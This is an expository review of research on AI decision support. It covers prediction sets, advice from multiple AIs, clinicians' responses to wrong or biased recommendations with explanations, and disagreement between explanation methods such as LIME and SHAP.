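Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories by what they showed. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the image classifier that produced the lists was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version of the system, people had to choose from the list. The lenient version also offered "Other", which let them pick any category.

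The strict version led to more right answers at every error rate worth considering, even though the lenient version gave people the same list and also let them choose an answer outside it. If a list contains the right answer 95% of the time, choosing outside it is a mistake 19 times out of 20, unless the person can tell which lists lack the right answer.

When a list contained the right answer, people were more likely to find it if the list was short, except with very easy photographs. Short lists omit the right answer more often, but they can still lead to more accurate decisions. Suppose 95% of short lists contain the right answer and people find it in 90% of those, for an accuracy of 85.5%. If 98% of longer lists contained it but people found it in only 85% of those, accuracy would fall to 83.3%.

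Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tried different error rates on people to find the best one. To save effort, they used each answer to test several lists. They assumed that someone who found the right answer on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that contained it.

With a strict list, someone who recognises a boat can't answer "boat" if it isn't on the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. It presents a way to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen level, and reports a trade-off between harm and accuracy on data from two human studies. A doctor who is responsible for the patient would probably not accept software that doesn't let her enter her diagnosis, even if it made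 doctors more accurate on average. The participants in the photograph study were members of the public who had no information beyond the picture, so the study can't show how specialists would do.

Some of the same researchers later applied strict lists to a series of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an AI scored every action from 0 to 1, and players could take only those that scored within a certain margin of the best, after a small random adjustment. A margin of 0 would leave one action, and a margin of 1 would leave them all. With this help, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and slightly more than 2% better than the AI playing alone. The AI could therefore have achieved most of the improvement without them,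 though people notably still added something to a much stronger player.

Purchasing software could use a margin because this doesn't require a record of right answers. With a margin of 0.2 points, its list would contain suppliers A and B. Somebody would have to choose the margin without a game score to test it against, and the buyer would still need to see excluded suppliers such as C separately.

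### Lists as advice

Cresswell and colleagues tested lists that people were free to ignore. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each group. In each task, one group had no help, one always saw the model's top three options, and one saw a prediction set of varying length. The researchers set the prediction sets to contain the right option about as often as the top three did. They told participants this rate but showed no probabilities, reasons or ranking.

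| Task | Options | Model's top pick was right | Average length of prediction set | Prediction set contained the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% |
| Types of names in Wikipedia sentences | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% |

People with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people who always saw three options in all three tasks, and significantly more accurate than people with no help. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with three options. The advantage was greatest when the prediction set contained a single option. Much of the benefit of varying the list's length therefore came from cases in which the model was confident enough to offer only one answer.

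No group saw only the model's top pick, so the experiment does not show that a list is better than a single recommendation. In two of the three tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the top pick than they did with any list. In the third, which used photographs, even people with no help were more accurate than the model.

People chose from the prediction set 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was very close to how often the set contained the right option. People given three options stuck to the list slightly too often in two of the tasks. This suggests that a list of varying length gives people a better sense of when to trust it. But people could match the overall rate by rejecting one list in twenty at random, so the match doesn't show that they rejected the lists that lacked the right option.

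The model was weak on a few kinds of object, such as bandages and buckets, and people with prediction sets tended to do worse on those than people with no help. Being free to choose an option outside the set therefore did not fully protect them when the right one was missing.

### What a bare list leaves out

In the emotion task, the prediction sets contained the right answer 92% of the time, but people chose it only 59% of the time. So in about a third of cases, people picked something else even though the right answer was on the list. Better lists could not have prevented these mistakes, but information about how the options differed might have.

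How much a short list helps depends on what the reader knows. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users: an expert who always recognises the right option if it is on the list, and someone who picks at random. If every list has two options and 90% of lists contain the right one, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. The guesser would do better with a single pick from any model that is right more than 45% of the time.

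Even an expert may need the probabilities, because the best treatment for the same list of diagnoses can depend on how likely each one is. Suppose a doctor sees a list of two diagnoses. A narrow drug treats only the first, while a broad one treats both but has side effects. Say that the narrow drug results in no harm to the patient if the first diagnosis is right and 10 points of harm if it is wrong. The broad drug results in 3 points if either diagnosis is right and 8 if neither is. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, the expected harm is 4.5 for the narrow drug and 4.0 for the broad one, so the broad drug is better. With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, it is 3.0 and 3.5, so the narrow drug is better.

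*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore calls the best use of a prediction set "underdefined". *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes taking the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the guarantee allows. In this example, that is always the broad drug, because the second diagnosis might be the true one. The narrow drug would then have a loss of 10, whereas the broad drug's expected loss is at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. This is a cautious rule for a doctor who has only the list, but it ignores any information in the model about which diagnosis is more likely. It also assumes that the 90% guarantee holds for each patient, which the usual method does not ensure.

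Printing accurate probabilities beside the options would help with the drugs. But the doctor would also need evidence for each option, as in the house-price experiment, to see why the second diagnosis is on the list or which test could rule it out. Bansal and colleagues suggest a short summary of the evidence for the leading options, with more detail for any option the user wants to examine. This seems a sensible compromise, since full explanations of four options would be a lot to read.

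### How many options to show

A list can also be useful when no option is right for everyone, because the system doesn't know exactly what the person wants. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, built a mathematical model of a shopper and an AI assistant. The shopper describes her taste, the assistant recommends some products, and she picks the one she likes best. Describing her taste more precisely takes more effort, and so does choosing from a longer list. They looked for the combination of precision and list length that leaves her best off.

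The list has to cover the preferences she doesn't state. If she doesn't mention three features that each come in three versions, the assistant needs 27 products to cover every combination. The best length therefore grows exponentially with the number of features in the model, though usually at a low rate. For a product with 15 relevant features, Dong and colleagues suggest a list of 15, although the growth rate they quote would give nine or ten.

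When the assistant draws products at random from those likely to suit a shopper, the best policy often combines a partial description of her taste with a list of several products. If the assistant can also give extra weight to what she said, the best policy for products with very many features is whichever takes less effort, either describing her taste fully or saying nothing and searching through the recommendations.

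These results depend on how the model counts effort. It assumes that effort is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 options to 20 adds no more effort than going from one to two. But for a buyer who has to read a file on each supplier, ten more files are more work than one more. The model also assumes that the buyer always finds the best option on the list. Both assumptions favour long lists. Dong and colleagues' argument is also purely theoretical, and they did not test how real shoppers behave.

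The idea that a list can replace a description is still useful in the supplier example. A buyer may not know whether price should have a weight of 0.50 or 0.52, but she may know at once which option she prefers when she sees A and B side by side. If the AI had recommended only one, it would have made that choice for her.

### Asking several AIs

A person can also collect alternatives by asking more than one system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, each with a short explanation, and answered again. Each AI was a simple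 decision tree that was right exactly 70% of the time.

With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the AIs had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes, and agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked. Participants nevertheless found it persuasive. This table covers the groups with three AIs, in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

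| Task | Switched to the majority's answer, 3–0 | Switched, 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, 3–0 | Kept a right answer, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs contradicted a participant who was right about someone's income, the participant kept the right answer about a fifth of the time. With one dissenting AI, participants were nearly three times as likely to keep it. But dissent also made participants less willing to switch when the majority was right, so it did not clearly improve their final answers in these cases.

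With five AIs, people again switched their answers less often in the reoffending and dating tasks when a single AI dissented, and their answers still improved after they read the advice. A three-to-two split left people with five explanations and two options that had almost equal support. Accuracy then did not improve in any task, and people became significantly less confident in the income and reoffending tasks.

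Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy. Varying what the AIs had learned from would have been more useful. A buyer who gets the same answer about suppliers from three chatbots has learned little if all three relied on the same out-of-date price list.

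## Clinicians given a recommendation with reasons

Most of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task. This is also true of wider research on reliance, where 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A doctor should be harder to mislead, because she may notice when a system's reasons for recommending the wrong drug don't fit her patient.

### Wrong advice with reasons attached

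For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment in August 2019 with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 short cases. Every case mentioned a drug that had already failed and a condition that made some other drugs unsuitable. Five experts had already rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose.

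Five cases came without advice. In the other 12, the screen listed five drugs, with the recommended one at the top, and showed estimates of how likely the patient was to stay on each. The researchers had written this advice themselves and made it wrong in a third of the cases. For example, they put venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. They changed only the top drug in these cases, so the other four were still reasonable.

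The advice came with no explanation, a placebo explanation that only mentioned the patient's diagnostic codes, four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice.

| Explanation | Score when the advice was right | Score when it was wrong |
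|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Right advice did not significantly improve clinicians' choices, and wrong advice made them significantly worse. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with facts from the patient's history, the only combination that was significantly worse than no advice. But it was not significantly worse than wrong advice without an explanation. So the experiment shows that reasons failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not show that reasons did additional harm.

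Seeing four reasonable drugs further down the list did not fully protect clinicians from the faulty advice either. They could compare all five drugs by the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each one, but those predictions were part of the advice. Every case with advice included the list, so nobody can tell whether it helped a little.

Clinicians also scored much lower by ignoring good advice. Their average score with advice was 0.356, while accepting every recommendation would have earned 0.667. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Clinicians had little reason to follow the advice, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn that the advice was usually right. Some of the low scores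 may also reflect reasonable disagreement with the five experts, since finding an antidepressant that works often takes trial and error.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) built explanations that could reveal a faulty model. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

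MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the three biases. One model always rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. A second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and a third for COPD whenever the X-ray had a certain image filter applied. Each clinician saw only one of these models.

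Clinicians working alone got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. These figures average three diagnoses per patient, and the bias affected only one of them. If the whole 11.3-point loss fell on that diagnosis, clinicians' accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points.

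The heat maps therefore recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help somewhat but are unlikely to make up for the whole loss.

The heat maps did contain a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use that warning, a clinician has to see that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bones thin with age and conclude that the model is reacting to the patient's age. She then still has to work out for herself whether the patient has pneumonia, since an 85-year-old may have it even if the model's reason was bad.

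Newer results for heat maps are similar. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could come from practice because the neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last.

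### Doses with no agreed right answer

A diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong, but many treatment decisions have no accepted answer. For example, doctors disagree widely about what doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set both doses for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the dose recommended by an AI trained on 17,083 past patients, or that dose with a list of the facts that had influenced it most.

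The AI's recommended dose changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Fluid doses changed by an average of 90 ml an hour with the recommendation alone and 85 ml with the explanation. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount in both conditions. Doctors spent 79 seconds on a case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation. The difference was not significant, so they probably did not study the explanation for long. Several commented that the facts it listed made no physiological sense.

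This experiment can't show whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, because nobody knew which doses were mistakes. A move of 90 ml towards the AI's dose might have been good or bad for the patient. The result is evidence against the concern that reasons always make advice more persuasive, though Nagendran and colleagues note that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could.

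Some of the same researchers then tested how physicians respond to AI mistakes that most specialists would recognise. In Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. For two of the six, the AI recommended an extreme dose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

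The physicians said they would have stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system had been about to carry them out. There were twice as many safe recommendations as dangerous ones, so about two in five of those they would have stopped were safe. The figure of 92% for dangerous recommendations in the paper's abstract includes physicians who would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion.

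The explanations seem to have played little part in this. The screen offered four kinds, including a contrastive explanation of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The 19 physicians who wore eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI's screen more often when the dose was dangerous, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. Instead, they more often wanted a senior or second opinion, in 57% of cases after a dangerous recommendation compared with 36% after a safe one.

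These physicians caught far more errors than the psychiatrists did, probably in large part because of the task. The recommended doses were extreme, and each physician had already chosen a dose, so the large difference was obvious. Psychiatrists looking at one unsuitable drug among 24 had no such signal. Every physician in the ward was also shown the explanations, so they might have caught fewer of the dangerous doses without them.

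### Looking at the reason instead of the schedule

An explanation can also change what a person examines before deciding. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues studied this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, an October 2026 preprint, with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or assistant managers. The program suggested changes to an existing schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off because her shift was overstaffed. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them.

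The program calculates a penalty for overstaffing, understaffing and broken rules, and searches for changes to single shifts that lower it. Its explanation gives the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". This is faithful, since the penalty did produce the suggestion, but it leaves out most of what a planner would want, including the size of the improvement, the other changes the program could have suggested, and what the change means for the nurse.

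Eleven participants found the explanations useful, five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, and three had not noticed them. On average, participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with explanations (4.50 out of six) as without (4.44), and their confidence was also almost the same.

With explanations, the median share of time participants spent looking at the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the share they spent looking at the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations partly replaced checking, and that people took them as reassurance rather than weighing them as evidence.

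That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Longer text takes longer to read, so the schedule's share of the reading time would fall somewhat even if everyone checked it as carefully as before. The average time on the schedule did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers do not claim a reliable change in absolute times. They also did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so looking less at the schedule may have done no harm. I would still worry if I ran the ward, because a planner might see from the schedule that a change breaks up a nurse's only free weekend.

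The same study tested whether planners could use information about uncertainty. The program forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. It showed the forecasts either as a plain line or as a line inside a shaded band, which was wider on less certain days. Average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. Lower confidence could be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but many participants had misread the band. When the researchers asked which days were most uncertain, people often picked the day when the band was highest rather than widest, even with a note explaining how to read it. One participant asked what she was supposed to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A program could print that suggestion next to the forecast.

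### What clinicians ask for

The developers of the cerebral palsy software found that clinicians don't always know in advance what they want explained. But in separate interviews by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians asked specifically for a comparison with the standard of care.

A psychiatrist who would normally start with a common antidepressant wants to know the reasons against using it for this patient. None of the explanations in the antidepressant experiment gave those reasons directly. The rules of thumb came closest, because they included reasons to avoid certain drugs. They also had the highest score when the advice was wrong, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

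The intensive care doctors showed a similar preference. Nagendran and colleagues asked them to rate how useful different kinds of information would be, on a scale up to 5. Trainees gave 2.98 to seeing other doctors' doses together with the AI's dose, and 2.22 to the AI's explanations. Senior doctors gave 2.39 and 1.97. The doctors also cared about how well researchers had tested a system, and rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than evidence from observational studies (3.33 against 3.01).

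The shift planners wanted the program to take account of colleagues' wishes, and several said this was why their own review was necessary. No explanation of the staffing penalty can tell them about those wishes, because the program had no data on them.

Clinicians' ratings of explanations are a poor guide to what will work. Doctors who found the AI's explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. In the review of medical imaging, a survey of 97 clinicians found that they considered one kind of heat map easy to understand and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether it would improve their diagnoses. Researchers should also test whether a comparison with the standard of care improves clinicians' decisions, including in cases where the standard treatment is better than the recommended one.

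### Explanations that let a person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the person check whether the recommendation is correct, which would explain why so many fail. Whether they describe the system's reasoning faithfully is largely irrelevant for this purpose, though it may matter to an engineer repairing the system.

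Their main example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve but quick to check. If the drawn path does cross a wall, however, the AI could still be right that the maze has a solution, because another path may exist.

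Suppose an AI lists a patient's age, sleep and earlier treatment as its main reasons for recommending a drug. The psychiatrist can confirm that these facts are true and still not know whether the drug is right. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* notes that the main factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, so a wrong recommendation can come with the same list as a right one.

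Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 experimental tests of complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In 24 tests, the explanation did not let the person check the AI's recommendation. The team failed to achieve complementary performance in 21 of these. It succeeded in the other three, but it also succeeded when the recommendation came with a confidence score and no explanation. In the remaining five tests, the explanation allowed checking, and the team achieved complementary performance every time. The tasks in those five tests were mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

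The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed checking. Their table also counts every test equally, regardless of size or quality, whereas a meta-analysis would combine the measured effects. The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues also does not fit their account well. Participants given both ChatGPT's explanation and Wikipedia passages could check many claims, but they were right about 77% of the time overall, no better than ChatGPT's 78%. A passage helps only if it contains the answer and the reader looks for it.

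To recommend a drug is to claim that it is better than the others, so an explanation that covers only that drug can't show that the recommendation is right, however easy it is to check. Similarly, a path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, but not that it is the shortest. The clinician can learn more by comparing the recommended drug with an alternative. If she knows a drug that suits the patient better, she has shown that the recommendation is wrong. If her alternative is worse, she has ruled out only that drug and would still have to compare the others.

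Some reasons for a recommendation are easier to check than others. A psychiatrist can look up whether a drug is suitable for someone with high blood pressure, but she can't check today whether the patient will still be taking it in three months. An explanation that separates these two kinds of reason would at least show her which ones she can check.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiment is among the five successes in Fok and Weld's table, argue that people use an explanation when checking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts advice without reading the reasons may be making a sensible choice about her time.

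Suppose a doctor expects the AI to be wrong in 20% of cases. Correcting a mistake takes her 30 minutes, and making the decision without the AI takes 10. If she accepts every recommendation, she spends an average of 6 minutes per case correcting mistakes (0.2 × 30). If an explanation takes one minute to read and lets her spot every mistake, she spends an average of 3 minutes per case (1 + 0.2 × 10), so checking saves time. If the explanation takes 6 minutes to read, the average rises to 8, and she would do better to accept the recommendation without reading the explanation.

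Explanations rarely expose every mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the share of its mistakes that the explanation exposes, *L* the cost of a mistake and *s* the time the decision takes without the AI. Checking saves *L* − *s* each time it exposes a mistake, so it is better than accepting the advice unread when its cost *c* satisfies

*c* < *p* × *q* × (*L* − *s*)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 4 minutes if the explanation exposes every mistake and 1 minute if it exposes a quarter of them. If it exposes none, reading it wastes time, however short it is. Fok and Weld focus mainly on *q*, while Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on whether *c* is low enough compared with the benefit.

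The two accounts make different predictions. If Fok and Weld are right, a list of influential facts won't help even a doctor who reads it carefully, and paying her more to be accurate won't change that. The other account predicts that the same explanation can be useless when the stakes are low and useful when they are high.

The intensive care results fit both. The list of facts could expose few mistakes, and the doctors spent hardly any extra time on it. Asking for a senior opinion, as some physicians in the simulated ward did, was a better check because a senior colleague can say whether the dose is wrong. Junior physicians asked 70% of the time and senior ones 28%, as the cost account would predict if juniors expect to learn more from asking.

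The heat maps fit Fok and Weld's account, since they showed what the model had used but not whether the patient was ill. The time and knowledge needed to work out why a model had highlighted bone may also have mattered. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* suggests that some participants may have rushed, and argues that some health professionals need a substantial amount of time to understand a model.

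The nurse-scheduling study is harder for Fok and Weld to explain. Planners could partly check an explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing", because the schedule showed how many nurses were on each shift. Yet they seem to have looked at the schedule less. The cost account can explain this by the fact that the names were fictitious and a bad schedule would have hurt nobody. If that is the reason, planners would check more carefully on a real ward, but they would also have less time.

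Sometimes a decisive way to check an AI recommendation already exists outside the software. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a standard checklist for judging whether a sore throat is a streptococcal infection. When the AI showed how much each symptom had contributed, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of the negative cases, compared with 30% with the checklist. Results did not differ significantly between the kinds of AI explanation, so the AI advice may have prompted the extra tests regardless of the explanation. A test costs money and delays treatment, but it can detect the infection directly, which a list of symptoms can't.

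### Testing the model instead of explaining each case

If explanations rarely expose mistakes, a hospital could instead try to find those mistakes before any doctor sees them. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that in medicine, thorough validation should replace explanations of individual cases. Validation means testing a system on patients whose data it was not trained on, preferably in several hospitals and in actual use. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better with them.

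The biased models support this view. A hospital that compared the pneumonia model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each age group, would quickly find that the model marked everyone over 80 as a likely case. That comparison would have revealed the bias better than 226 clinicians did with heat maps. Validation can also correct the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. An AI that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend unusual doses, and a doctor who judges them by her own habits may reject advice that would have helped. Festor and colleagues describe this dilemma, which only evidence about patient outcomes can resolve.

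The testing has to resemble real use, however. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for kidney injury that did well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals introduced it. Testers also have to think of the right groups to compare. Few would have thought to test the COPD model separately on X-rays that had passed through a particular filter. Explanations can help testers find such problems before the system reaches a doctor. The CLIX-M checklist recommends looking at which factors matter most across all of a model's predictions, since an unexpectedly large role for age or sex may indicate bias.

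The strongest reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation measures how a system performs across a group of patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. Knowing that a system is right for 95% of patients does not help her recognise the other 5%. She may also have information that the system lacks, such as that the patient stopped taking a similar drug because it made him drowsy. To use this, she has to know whether the recommendation already reflects it.

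Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that this describes what an explanation ought to do, and that the explanations in these experiments mostly didn't do it. That answer is convincing for estimates, such as the probability of pneumonia. If a model's estimates have proved accurate for patients like this one, a heat map adds little.

It is less convincing for the choice between treatments. Suppose a trial shows that patients who take the recommended antidepressant recover slightly more often than those who take the runner-up, but gain more weight. The trial can establish both differences, but not how much weight gain this patient should accept for a slightly better chance of recovery. The doctor and the patient can weigh that only if the system shows them the runner-up and the drawbacks of each drug.

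## Explanation methods that give different reasons for one choice

The heat maps on chest X-rays came from one of many post-hoc methods. Two such methods can give different reasons for the same recommendation.

### Three ways to get reasons out of a model

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search are common methods that run the model on altered inputs and work out an explanation from the outputs, without using the model's internals.

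In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Suppose a hospital's model gives a treatment a score for each patient. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a formula that multiplies a few of the facts by coefficients and adds up the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real record. The facts with the largest coefficients become the explanation. A different random batch of copies, or a different definition of "close", can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in this procedure.

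Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the model's average score over all patients, and adds this patient's facts one at a time. Each fact gets credit for the change in the score when it comes in. That change can depend on which facts are already there, so SHAP averages the credit over every possible order:

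credit for fact *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of facts that came in before *i*, and *v* is the model's average output given only the facts in the brackets. The credits add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline. Twenty facts form more than a million possible sets, so the software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

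Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the record that gives a different output. For a refused loan, it might find that the bank's model would have accepted the applicant if they had $1,000 less debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. They are not meant to show how the model works inside. A doctor could also use one to see which facts to double-check. But somebody has to define "smallest", for instance by deciding whether $1,000 less debt is a smaller change than another year in the same job.

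### When either of two tests is enough

Suppose a system recommends treatment A if at least one of two tests is positive, and treatment B otherwise. A patient has tested positive on both. A recommendation of A counts as 1 and a recommendation of B counts as 0.

The simplest attribution method deletes one fact at a time, which here means changing one test result to negative. The other test is still positive, so the system still recommends A, and the method gives each test a score of zero.

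A Shapley value calculation can start from a patient with two negative tests, for whom the system recommends B. Changing the first test to positive raises the output from 0 to 1, and then changing the second adds nothing, so the first test gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the second test gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each test one half.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion shows whether the recommendation depends on one test result when everything else stays the same. Shapley values divide the credit for moving the recommendation from B to A among the results. A doctor might wrongly conclude from the two zeros that the tests had nothing to do with the recommendation, or from the two halves that a faulty test would remove half the case for A.

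Now compare a stricter system that recommends A only if both tests are positive:

| Rule for recommending A | Deletion | Shapley values | Smallest change that leads to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either test positive | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Both tests negative |
| Both tests positive | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | One test negative |

The Shapley values are the same for both rules, but the difference between the rules matters to a doctor who distrusts one of the tests. If either test is enough, her doubts about the one she distrusts don't affect the recommendation. If the system needs both, a single false positive means it should have recommended B. The smallest change gives her this information, and so would a sentence stating the rule, if the system had one to print.

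LIME's coefficients for the either-test rule depend on the altered records. If the software draws all four combinations of results equally often and weights them equally, each test gets a coefficient of one half. If it changes only one test result at a time, each gets zero. The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If the hospital compares this patient with others whose doctors referred them because of a positive first test, both tests get zero, because the system would have recommended A for all of them.

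### How data scientists handled conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared more about whether two methods picked the same main features, in the same order and with the same sign.

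The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column shows each measure applied to an invented example in which two methods explain the same loan decision. In order of importance, one method lists bankruptcy (against the loan), income (for) and age (for), and the other lists bankruptcy (for), age (for) and income (for).

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
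| Rank agreement | Share listed by both in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share listed by both with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

The two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. A loan officer would presumably care most about whether bankruptcy has a positive or negative sign.

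Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Their four datasets covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, news sentences, and photographs. The defendants' data included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend.

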